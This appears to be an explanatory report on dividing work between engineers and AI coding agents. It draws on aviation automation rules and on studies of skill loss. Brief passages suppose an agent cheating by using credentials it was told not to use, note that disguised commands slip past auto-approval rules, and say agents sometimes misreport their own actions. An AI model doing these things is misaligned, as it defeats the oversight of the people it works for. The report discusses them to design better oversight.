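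But the supplier can also change the settings. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Enterprise plan used to start in manual mode by default. In newer versions, interactive sessions normally start in auto mode on every plan. A company whose policy was "use the default mode" would have switched from having a person approve most actions to having an AI model review them, without anyone at the company deciding to. An employer should name the mode it wants and lock it in the settings.

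Auto mode blocks some actions that matter to the payments team, including deploying to the live service and merging a change that no human has approved. Engineers can clear some blocks by naming the action and what makes it risky. They can also add restrictions in conversation, such as asking the agent to wait for a review before deploying. But the agent may lose that instruction when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule in the settings for anything that needs a guarantee.

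Even written rules can have gaps. Microsoft warns that its rules for automatically approving typed commands are a convenience and not a security boundary, since a disguised command can get past them. If an agent might cheat, the payments team would do better to withhold the deployment password than to rely on a rule against using it.

Permissions also have little to do with the quality of the work. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* warns that its permission modes don't replace code review, because an agent can stay within its permissions and write code with faulty logic. The change that double-charged customers could have passed every permission check. If anything, enforcing permissions in software makes the FAA's worry about responsibility more pressing, because an engineer who knows that the software checks permissions may assume that it also checks the change.

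### A rule for the payments team

The team could skip the numbers and answer four questions for each kind of work, namely who drafts the change, who decides that it should go live, who deploys it, and who checks the result. Drafting roughly covers the first two of Parasuraman and colleagues' functions, and deciding and deploying match the other two. Checking is an addition, because Friday's change went wrong after it was live and nobody had the job of watching it.

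| Kind of work | Drafts | Decides | Executes | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on help pages | Agent | Agent | Agent | An engineer reads a sample each week |
| Internal tools that don't touch payments | Agent | One engineer | Agent | Automatic tests that the agent can't alter |
| Charging, retrying or refunding payments | Agent | An engineer who can explain the change | The same engineer, for 1% of customers first | A second engineer watches duplicate payments for an hour |
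| Restoring the old code during a fault | Nobody, as the code already exists | On-call engineer | On-call engineer | On-call engineer, using the same graph |
| The agent's permissions and tests | An engineer | Team lead | An administrator | A second engineer |

On a five-level scale, the second and third rows might well get the same number, since the agent drafts and a person approves in both. But the rows differ in who deploys and who watches, and those differences would have mattered most on Friday. The retry change belongs in the third row. Under that row's rules, it would have gone to 1% of customers first, and the second engineer would have had a good chance of seeing the double charges before the change reached the other 99%.

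The extra checking doesn't take much time. If three changes a day affect payments and each needs an hour of watching, the team spends three of its 64 daily working hours on this, or about 5%. It could reduce that time by releasing the three changes together, although a fault would then be harder to trace to one of them.

Software can enforce some of these answers. The team can deny the agent access to payments deployments, require a named person's approval, and keep the tests where the agent can't edit them. Software can't easily verify that the engineer understands the change or is looking at the graph. The team needs to assign each of those duties to a named person, much as an airline always has one pilot flying and one monitoring.

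The best argument for keeping levels is that a number is easier to remember than a table. The team could get most of that benefit by naming the table's rows, so that an engineer can label a change "payments" and everyone knows which rules apply. This is close to the FAA's idea of strategies for particular situations, and to the ready-made combinations in Codex. Names also avoid a problem with numbered levels, since a team at level 3 may feel it should be working towards level 4.

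## When to take work back from AI

The payments team has decided which jobs go to the agent and which to engineers, but not when an engineer should take a job back. Airlines handle this with step-down rules.

### Airbus's four golden rules

Airbus teaches pilots four "golden rules", which Airbus' *What about golden rules for pilots* (2019) describes as high-level guidelines for flying modern aircraft and working with their autoflight systems. Airbus' *Safety First* (2013), an issue of the company's safety magazine, lists them:

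1. Fly, navigate and communicate, in that order.
2. Use the appropriate level of automation at all times.
3. Understand the display of autopilot modes at all times.
4. "Take action if things do not go as expected."

Under the fourth rule, the step-down rule, the crew should react "without delay" if the aircraft doesn't follow the intended path. The pilot flying moves from managed guidance, in which the flight management system directs the autopilot, to selected guidance, in which the pilot dials in a heading or altitude. If the autopilot is already in selected guidance, the pilot flying takes manual control. The pilot monitoring first questions what is happening, then challenges the other pilot if that isn't enough, and finally takes over.

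Crews should also switch to a lower level of automation when they no longer understand it, and Ong and colleagues add that they should stay at that level until they understand it again.

Suppose a controller changes the route during a descent, and the aircraft turns left when the crew expected it to turn right. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000), which gives advice on preventing accidents during approach and landing, suggests steps like these:

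1. The pilot selects a heading on the panel, and the autopilot turns the aircraft to it.
2. If that doesn't work, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and steers by hand, using the flight director.
3. If the flight director is also misleading, the pilot turns it off and flies by the basic instruments or by looking outside.

The pilot can also take over the thrust at any point, so this differs from the fixed ladder that the FAA rejected. A crew only needs to know a simpler option than the one it is using and doesn't have to rank every combination.

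Like Vanderburgh's class, the note warns against reprogramming the computer during a problem. Crews should wait until the aircraft is back on the right path and at the right speed.

The evidence for the rule is thin. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that poor interaction with autoflight systems contributed to 20% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. That shows a need for some rule, but not that this one works. Airbus cites a Qantas flight in 2010 whose crew used the golden rules after an engine broke apart, a failure for which they had no procedure. Everyone survived, but the crew had plenty of fuel, which gave them time, and Airbus was promoting its own rules.

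### Acting before anyone knows the cause

The FAA uses the term "unintended autoflight state" for any situation in which the automation is guiding or controlling the aircraft in a way the pilots didn't intend, even if the equipment is working properly. An example is a pilot dialing in the wrong altitude and the autopilot flying to it. Whoever notices should tell the other pilot, and the crew should go back to the previous setting or disconnect the system before looking for the cause.

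This definition works well for AI agents because, when an agent does something unwanted, it can take a long time to work out whether the model made a mistake or the instructions were unclear. A worker who has to work that out before stepping in will often be too late.

Taking over can create confusion about who is in control, so the FAA recommends a three-step spoken exchange. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other answers, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to confirm the handover.

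The FAA describes accidents and incidents in which both pilots ended up flying and nobody was monitoring, which is why the procedure matters. Switching from flying to monitoring is usually harder than the reverse, because a pilot who suddenly has to give up control may be startled or still wondering why. The FAA also wants airlines to define when one pilot may take over from the other. For example, a "two-challenge rule" typically lets the pilot monitoring take over if the other pilot doesn't respond adequately to two challenges.

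### Air France 447

A step-down rule assumes that a person chooses when to take over. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had no such choice. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, and two first officers were at the controls. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators, describes what happened next:

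| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot and then the autothrottle disconnect, probably because ice crystals have blocked the speed sensors. The pilot flying says, "I have the controls," and raises the nose. |
| 11 seconds | The pilot monitoring says they have lost the speed readings. |
| 46 seconds | A continuous warning of a stall (a loss of lift) begins, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose. |
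| About 1 minute | The speed readings agree again. |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The pilot monitoring takes control without the proper callout. The other pilot takes it back almost at once, also without one. |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. |
| About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Both first officers are moving their controls at the same time. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

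The flight director's bars also disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, so the crew went from nearly full automation to almost none within seconds, with no chance to try selected guidance first.

A procedure is of little use if people don't recognize the problem it is meant for. BEA found that the crew didn't connect the procedure for losing the speed readings with what they were seeing, even though all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings during the 2008–2009 training season.

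The pilots needed a safe first action they could take before they knew what was wrong. The aircraft had been flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and the pilot flying raised it to as much as 11 degrees within ten seconds. Keeping the nose and thrust roughly where they had been would probably have kept the aircraft safe for the minute it took the speed readings to recover. The unannounced changes of control came later, when the aircraft was already stalling, so a proper handover might not have saved it.

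Workers can also lose an AI agent without warning, for example when a supplier has an outage or a login expires. Agents also sometimes stop on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, found that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Missing passwords or access caused 12% of the stops the agent made itself.

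Most of these stops are harmless because the work can wait. A fault in a live payments system needs immediate attention, so an employer needs one rule for when workers may choose to take over and another for when they have to. The rule for when they have to should start with a step the worker can take quickly, without the agent and before knowing the cause.

### Signs a worker can see

For the times when workers do have a choice, they need triggers they can observe. Four seem useful:

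| Trigger | Example on the payments team | Why it could be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An unexplained change in results | Duplicate payments rise after a deployment | Customers may really be buying the same thing twice |
| Repeated failed attempts | The same test fails after two fixes | Some faults take several tries |
| An action outside the task | The agent edits the refund code when asked to fix retries | The two may depend on each other |
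| Output the worker can't explain | An engineer can't say why the new code charges each card only once | The code may be right and the engineer inexperienced |

Workers can use all of these triggers without following the agent's displayed reasoning. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, several participants said they don't always read this reasoning closely because there is too much of it or it takes too long.

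The triggers work only if someone notices the problem, which is far from certain. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but still missed defects that had no obvious signs.

The triggers resemble the reasons people already give for stepping in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each doing 20 tasks with an agent that operates websites. People stepped in when the agent chose the wrong item, got stuck in a loop or ignored a requirement such as a price limit. Some also took over before anything had gone wrong because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. That is a good reason to add a fifth trigger for when the agent's next action would be irreversible.

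### When people actually interrupt agents

Few developers seem to watch an agent closely enough to use these triggers as it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Some relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One had noticed agents starting to do "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour.

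Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Most of the tasks the developers gave to agents were small. People who hand over longer jobs may well watch the agents more closely, or there may just be more for them to overlook.

Running time alone is a poor trigger for taking work back from AI, because normal running times keep changing. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. But the longest 0.1% of its runs lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. A 30-minute limit set in September would have interrupted many more runs that were going well by January.

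Anthropic's data also show that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without any approvals also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every action and step in when something goes wrong. Pilots use an autopilot in a similar way, but the figures don't show whether users stepped in soon enough. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would need more interruptions.

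Most interruptions don't look like attempts to take the work back. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to give the agent missing information or correct it (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People said they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves in only 14% of cases. Claude sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

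Correcting an agent partway through may be less effective than its popularity suggests. Two of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it inefficient or unreliable, and one of them would instead stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Similarly, participants in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people sharing a workspace with an agent, gave it directions when they thought that would be enough, worked alongside it when doing something themselves was easier, and stopped it when they expected it to fail anyway.

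Some evidence supports stopping at the first surprise. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. They often ended the task when the agent did something they didn't expect, and in 14 of 16 tasks supervision made them less likely to fall for the manipulation. But supervising was tiring and narrowed their attention. The tasks they ended also didn't get done, so stopping early makes most sense when a task is easy to restart.

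### Inheriting half-finished work

Pausing an agent is usually much easier than pausing an aircraft. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that users are "always in control" and can interrupt its agent, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. The research institute doubts that putting a person in charge is enough to make an agent safe. A stop button also doesn't determine what happens to work already under way.

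Suppose the payments agent is moving customer records to a new format when an engineer stops it. Half the records may now be in a format that the old code can't read. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) asks whether an agent in this position should stop immediately or finish the current step, and how to undo recent actions safely. An employer should know the answers before relying on the stop button.

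Most individual actions by AI agents can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample from its customers' agents, or one in 125, were irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so some agents will take hardly any and others will take many.

The amount of work to take back is often a bigger problem than undoing it. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot takes over one aircraft, which they have trained to fly, but an engineer who stops an agent may take over thousands of lines of unfamiliar code. At a careful 300 lines an hour, one person would need 450 hours, or about 11 working weeks, to read the 135,000 lines that the four GitLab engineers produced in two weeks.

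One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size had taken quite a while, because an agent had written the code and it was hard to understand.

Taking over from an agent should often mean going back to the last version that someone understood, then doing a smaller part of the job by hand or with closer supervision. Little work is lost if the agent has been working in small pieces and saving a version after each. If it has spent a week on one enormous change, the team may have to choose between trusting all of it and throwing it all away. An employer that wants people to be able to take work back has to limit how much an agent does between checks.

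Some work is too large or too difficult to do by hand, even for people who have kept up their skills. The fallback then has to be something else, such as waiting, using an older system or suspending the service.

### The payments team's step-down rule

For a live fault, the team might set the trigger at more than three duplicate payments in ten minutes. The number is invented, and a real team would base it on how many duplicates it normally sees. The on-call engineer can also act on any change in payments that nobody can explain. The first actions are the same either way:

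1. Tell the team, "I have payments."
2. Pause the agent and block its access to the live service.
3. Restore the last code that worked.
4. Watch duplicate payments for ten minutes, and turn off automatic retries if they keep appearing.

Nobody asks the agent for a fix until the duplicates have stopped. The engineer blocks the agent's access before restoring the code because it might change something while the engineer is working. If the agent is down, the engineer skips the second step and does the rest as usual. With retries off, some payments will fail that would have worked on a second attempt, but that is better than charging people twice.

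If the alarm were false, the team would lose a good change for an evening. Under the rule, the engineer would have restored the old code on Friday instead of asking for the fix that made things worse.

The team can be more relaxed about work that isn't live. An engineer stops the agent if it fails twice to fix the same fault, edits something outside the task or makes a change the engineer can't explain. The engineer then returns to the last approved version and either gives the agent a smaller task or writes the change by hand.

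If the on-call engineer passes the incident to a colleague, they use the pilots' three-step exchange with "payments" in place of "the flight controls". The first engineer then watches the graph while the second works on the fault, so that they don't both deploy fixes. A short note goes with the handover. Friday's might have looked like this if the team had followed the rule:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
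| Who is in charge | The on-call engineer until 7:10 p.m., then a senior engineer |
| Effect on customers | 212 charged twice, with no new cases since 6:52 p.m. |
| What is running now | Thursday's retry code, with automatic retries on |
| What the agent did | Deployed one approved change at 6:00 p.m., with no other jobs still running |
| What restoring the code didn't undo | The 212 extra charges, which need refunds |
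| What people have tried | Restoring the old code |
| What nobody knows yet | Why only some customers paid twice |
| When the agent can resume | When the senior engineer can explain the fault and a new test catches it |

The engineer should take the entry on the agent's actions from the deployment log, since agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

The last entry is easy to forget. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes that human interventions should end automatically after a set time or event, with a clear sign that the automation has resumed. This prevents people from forgetting to switch the automation back on, and works well for something like a heating system. Automatic resumption would be risky here, because the agent could start changing payments code again before anyone had found the fault. Instead, the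 team could set a reminder for Monday morning and have the senior engineer decide whether to restore the agent's access.

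## Do automation and AI weaken skill?

Restoring the old payments code takes a few rehearsed steps, but someone then has to find out why some customers paid twice. The senior engineer who takes over the incident used to trace faults by hand but has mostly left that to the agent since it arrived. The two newer engineers have never traced a fault alone. A rule that tells people to take over is useful only if they can do the work, so an employer needs to know what happens to their skills while a machine does that work.

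### Three effects that look alike

Someone who normally works with AI may do badly without it because they have lost a skill (deskilling) or never acquired it (never-skilling). They may also have short-term dependence, meaning they still have the skill but do worse just after losing the tool, perhaps because they keep waiting for its prompts.

| Effect | Example on the payments team | First day without AI | After a few weeks without it |
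|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A senior engineer can no longer trace faults | Worse than the same engineer used to be | Still worse, though relearning is usually faster than learning |
| Never-skilling | A newer engineer has always asked the agent | Worse than colleagues who learned without AI | Still worse, and improving at a beginner's pace |
| Short-term dependence | An engineer forgets to check logs that the agent usually checks | Worse than usual | Back to normal |

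In all three cases, people do badly on their first day without the tool, so a single test around then can't tell the cases apart. Few studies include both an earlier test, which would show whether the person ever had the skill, and a later one, which would show whether it comes back.

### Hand skills and thinking skills in the cockpit

Pilots have worked with automation for decades. The best-known test of the skills they retain is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), in which Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

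Hand flying held up fairly well. The researchers counted an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During the arrival, pilots missed 8% of their speed targets with the autopilot on, 23% by hand with the flight director, and 15% by hand without it. Altitude errors rose from 2% to 10%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand skills as largely intact. That description may be a little generous, because with only 16 pilots a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance.

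The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks. They had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, without the flight management system or its map. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on their charts. Nearly all of the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what came next.

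The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument faults, then made instruments fail. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave a false reading, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the others, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet off their altitude. When all the speed readings became unreliable, as on Air France 447, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times.

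This study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. The copilot also had instructions not to point out problems, which made the test harder than a real flight. Eleven of the pilots flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but none had recently practiced radio navigation, so some of the gap between their hand skills and thinking skills could come from unequal practice.

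However, an older experiment that did test pilots beforehand found the same split. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots controlled the aircraft almost as well as before, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal situations. They lost these skills by not flying at all, which is a more extreme change than flying with automation.

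### Recent practice beats long experience

Hand skills do fade somewhat, and a finer measure picks it up. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. Each flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind without the autopilot or flight director, and the researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the ideal path. The four groups differed widely in experience and recent practice:

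| Group | Average total flight hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Short-haul pilots flew more accurately than long-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or the time since flight school. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had found much the same. An examiner rated a significant proportion of those pilots poor at a demanding hand-flying task. The pilots' performance, including their control of airspeed, depended on how much they had recently flown by hand rather than on their longer-term experience.

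Pilots' hand skills are probably rusty, but these results don't really conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that those skills were largely intact. A pilot can deviate from the ideal path more than before and still be within 300 feet of the right altitude.

In *Stirring the Pot*, a second analysis of the same flights, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between fleets. Short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots the larger A340, so the aircraft might explain part of the difference, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. The study also had no earlier scores for the same pilots.

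More importantly, both fleets were highly automated. The long-haul pilots had made fewer landings because their flights were longer, which would be true even without an autopilot. The study is therefore good evidence that skills fade without practice, but only indirect evidence that automation weakens them. This suggests that staff who use AI every day may keep a skill if they still do enough of the work themselves.

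Pilots may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic instrument maneuvers without automation. Performance on every maneuver was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, yet the pilots believed they were still highly skilled.

### Why office work may be more exposed

A pilot flying without a map display has to keep a mental picture of the flight and update it. Casner described this to Inside Science, a science news service, as "flat-out intellectual work". Engineers do something similar when they trace a payments fault using a mental picture of how the code fits together, and so do lawyers when they remember which clauses in a contract affect each other.

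Office jobs require very little manual skill comparable to steering a plane. A lawyer who hasn't drafted a memo for a year can still type, but clients don't pay lawyers for their typing. If thinking skills fade faster than manual skills, office workers could lose more of what makes them useful than pilots do.

The findings about pilots may not fully apply to office work. The pilots had stopped using radio navigation altogether, while most office skills overlap with other parts of the job. A lawyer who leaves memos to an AI assistant may still read contracts closely when negotiating. Reviewing can also involve some of the same thinking as doing the work. An engineer who carefully reviews code an AI agent wrote also thinks about how the system works, though one who skims it doesn't.

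The other reason is that attention may protect thinking skills. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Actively following the automation may help pilots keep their skills, or people who are easily distracted may just navigate worse. A correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

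### Fewer growths found without AI

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was about 28 years.

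After the AI system was introduced, it turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

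But a lot else changed during those six months. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer growths. Osmani also doubts that people with such long experience could lose a skill in three months.

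The patients may have changed too. With AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% without it before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's apparent benefit in earlier trials may partly reflect doctors having become worse at working without it. A simpler explanation for the lower rate is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study's adjustments should account for some of that difference, but the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

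Some of the fall may also be due to chance. The highest detection rate at any center, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

Margondai and colleagues add that some other measures didn't get significantly worse, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. For example, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are rare and often large, so doctors who had become less alert might miss more small growths and still find nearly all of the advanced ones.

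Even if AI caused the fall, the fall might not be deskilling. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable AI may watch less closely for growths and put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need without AI. This is a reasonable way to think about dividing work, but it doesn't help patients examined when the AI is off.

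Short-term dependence could also explain the result. The doctors switched between working with and without AI, so they may have carried a habit of waiting for the marks on the screen into the days without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was on. In a reply to the letter, three of the researchers describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

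### Testing doctors after the AI had gone

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens once AI is gone altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

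| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but the trial showed no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients.

The two colonoscopy studies are compatible if doctors become dependent on AI while they use it and recover afterwards, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The Polish study, by Budzyń and colleagues, tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a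 growth, so they are evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one.

The Norwegian trial could still have missed a real loss. It didn't count growths under 5 millimeters, which a less alert doctor would probably miss first. The experienced doctors also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline. Three of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. No group went without AI for the whole period, so the trial couldn't show how much the doctors would have improved anyway.

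Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection of growths without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding growths got better, though ordinary learning over three years could explain that.

Evidence from the rest of medicine is scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning, with searches in July and August 2026. The Polish study was the only direct evidence Sánchez found on doctors' unaided skill after AI use, and Sánchez treats it as an early signal, not proof. The evidence is far too weak for a hospital to ban AI to protect its doctors' skills, or to assume they can manage without AI.

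### People who learn with AI

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger because researchers can randomly choose who learns with AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. During math practice, some used a version of GPT-4 much like an ordinary chatbot, some used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

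The chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without AI. Practice grades were therefore a poor measure of how much the students had learned.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied work closer to the payments team's. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant, and the AI group averaged 50% against 67% for the others. On average, the AI group learned less, and it wasn't significantly faster on the tasks.

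How much developers learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over all the coding learned little, while those who asked it to explain things or answer conceptual questions did better on the quiz. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same difficulty. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the AI was removed. The study links their weaker results to help that replaced their own reasoning, but people who were already struggling probably also asked more often.

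Other evidence suggests that tools can help people learn. Margondai and colleagues cite two pooled analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Students with a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do that for them. The tutor that gave only hints may have done no harm because it left such decisions to students.

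*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI had better quality measures in their later work than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

Evidence from competitive programming covers a longer period and many more people. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao checked which of them reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit a pattern in which people qualify if they use AI alongside their own practice but not if they use it in place of practice. Both groups can submit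 equally good work on the website, so no one can tell from that work who has the skill.

The payments company therefore has more reason to worry about its two newer engineers than about the six who learned before the agent arrived. But the experiments were short. The developers took their quiz right after a single session with a library that was new to them. Those who did badly might still learn it when they need it, and nobody knows whether they would have caught up after a month on the job.

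### What would settle the question

Companies have plenty of data on AI use, but it mostly records finished work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data can cover huge numbers of people without showing whether they are learning, while experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. The payments company's records show which engineer approved each change, but not whether that engineer could have written it.

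A study that settled the question would have to follow people for much longer than the experiments have, with a comparison group that the colonoscopy studies lacked. It might work like this:

1. Test experienced and new workers without AI, using problems they haven't seen before.
2. Randomly choose half of each group to work with AI for a year, and record how much everyone still does by hand.
3. Test everyone without AI on the first day after the year ends, then again after a month of unaided work.
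4. Have people who don't know who used AI grade all the tests.

If experienced AI users' skills had declined and were still lower after the month, that would indicate deskilling. If they had caught up by then, the decline was short-term dependence. If new workers who had used AI remained behind the other new workers, that would indicate never-skilling. The record of work done by hand would help show whether AI itself caused the harm or people had just practiced less, which is unclear from the comparison between short-haul and long-haul pilots.

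The study would have to randomly assign workers, not days, to use AI or work without it. In the Polish centers, the date determined which patients got AI, but every doctor used it, so there were no doctors without AI to compare them with. The study would also have to be large. A colonoscopy trial would need roughly 800 procedures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, even if the results were all independent. Because results from the same doctor tend to be similar, the trial would need more procedures than that, and probably dozens of doctors.

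Few employers would keep half their staff from using AI for a year, and a hospital might be wrong to do so if AI finds more growths. Employers could instead give AI to teams at randomly chosen times and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. This would measure any loss of skill in the first months of use reasonably well, but once every team had AI, there would be no comparison group for measuring slower losses.

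The result would also depend on how much work the tool left to people. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had an assistant that answered questions and wrote code on request. The payments team's agent can do the whole repair, so the team's engineers could learn even less from the work than those developers did.

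## How to require practice without AI

Few employers will run a year-long study before deciding how much their staff should practice. The FAA saw signs that pilots' hand flying was getting worse, but it also lacked good evidence on how much practice would fix it. It has relied mostly on encouragement, backed by a few legal minimums.

### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

In 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to include hand flying in ordinary flights and training. According to Gan and Gan, the agency cited an increase in handling errors and reasoned that constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. The FAA issued a second alert on manual flying proficiency in 2017, and the 2022 circular gives much more detailed advice.

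In the circular, the FAA tells airlines to permit and encourage hand flying. Pilots should at least occasionally fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the whole flight. The captain decides case by case, after considering things like the weather, time of day, traffic, the crew's experience and condition, and any fault in the aircraft. For example, a tired crew approaching a busy airport in a storm should probably leave the autopilot on, but the same crew might fly by hand on a clear, quiet morning.

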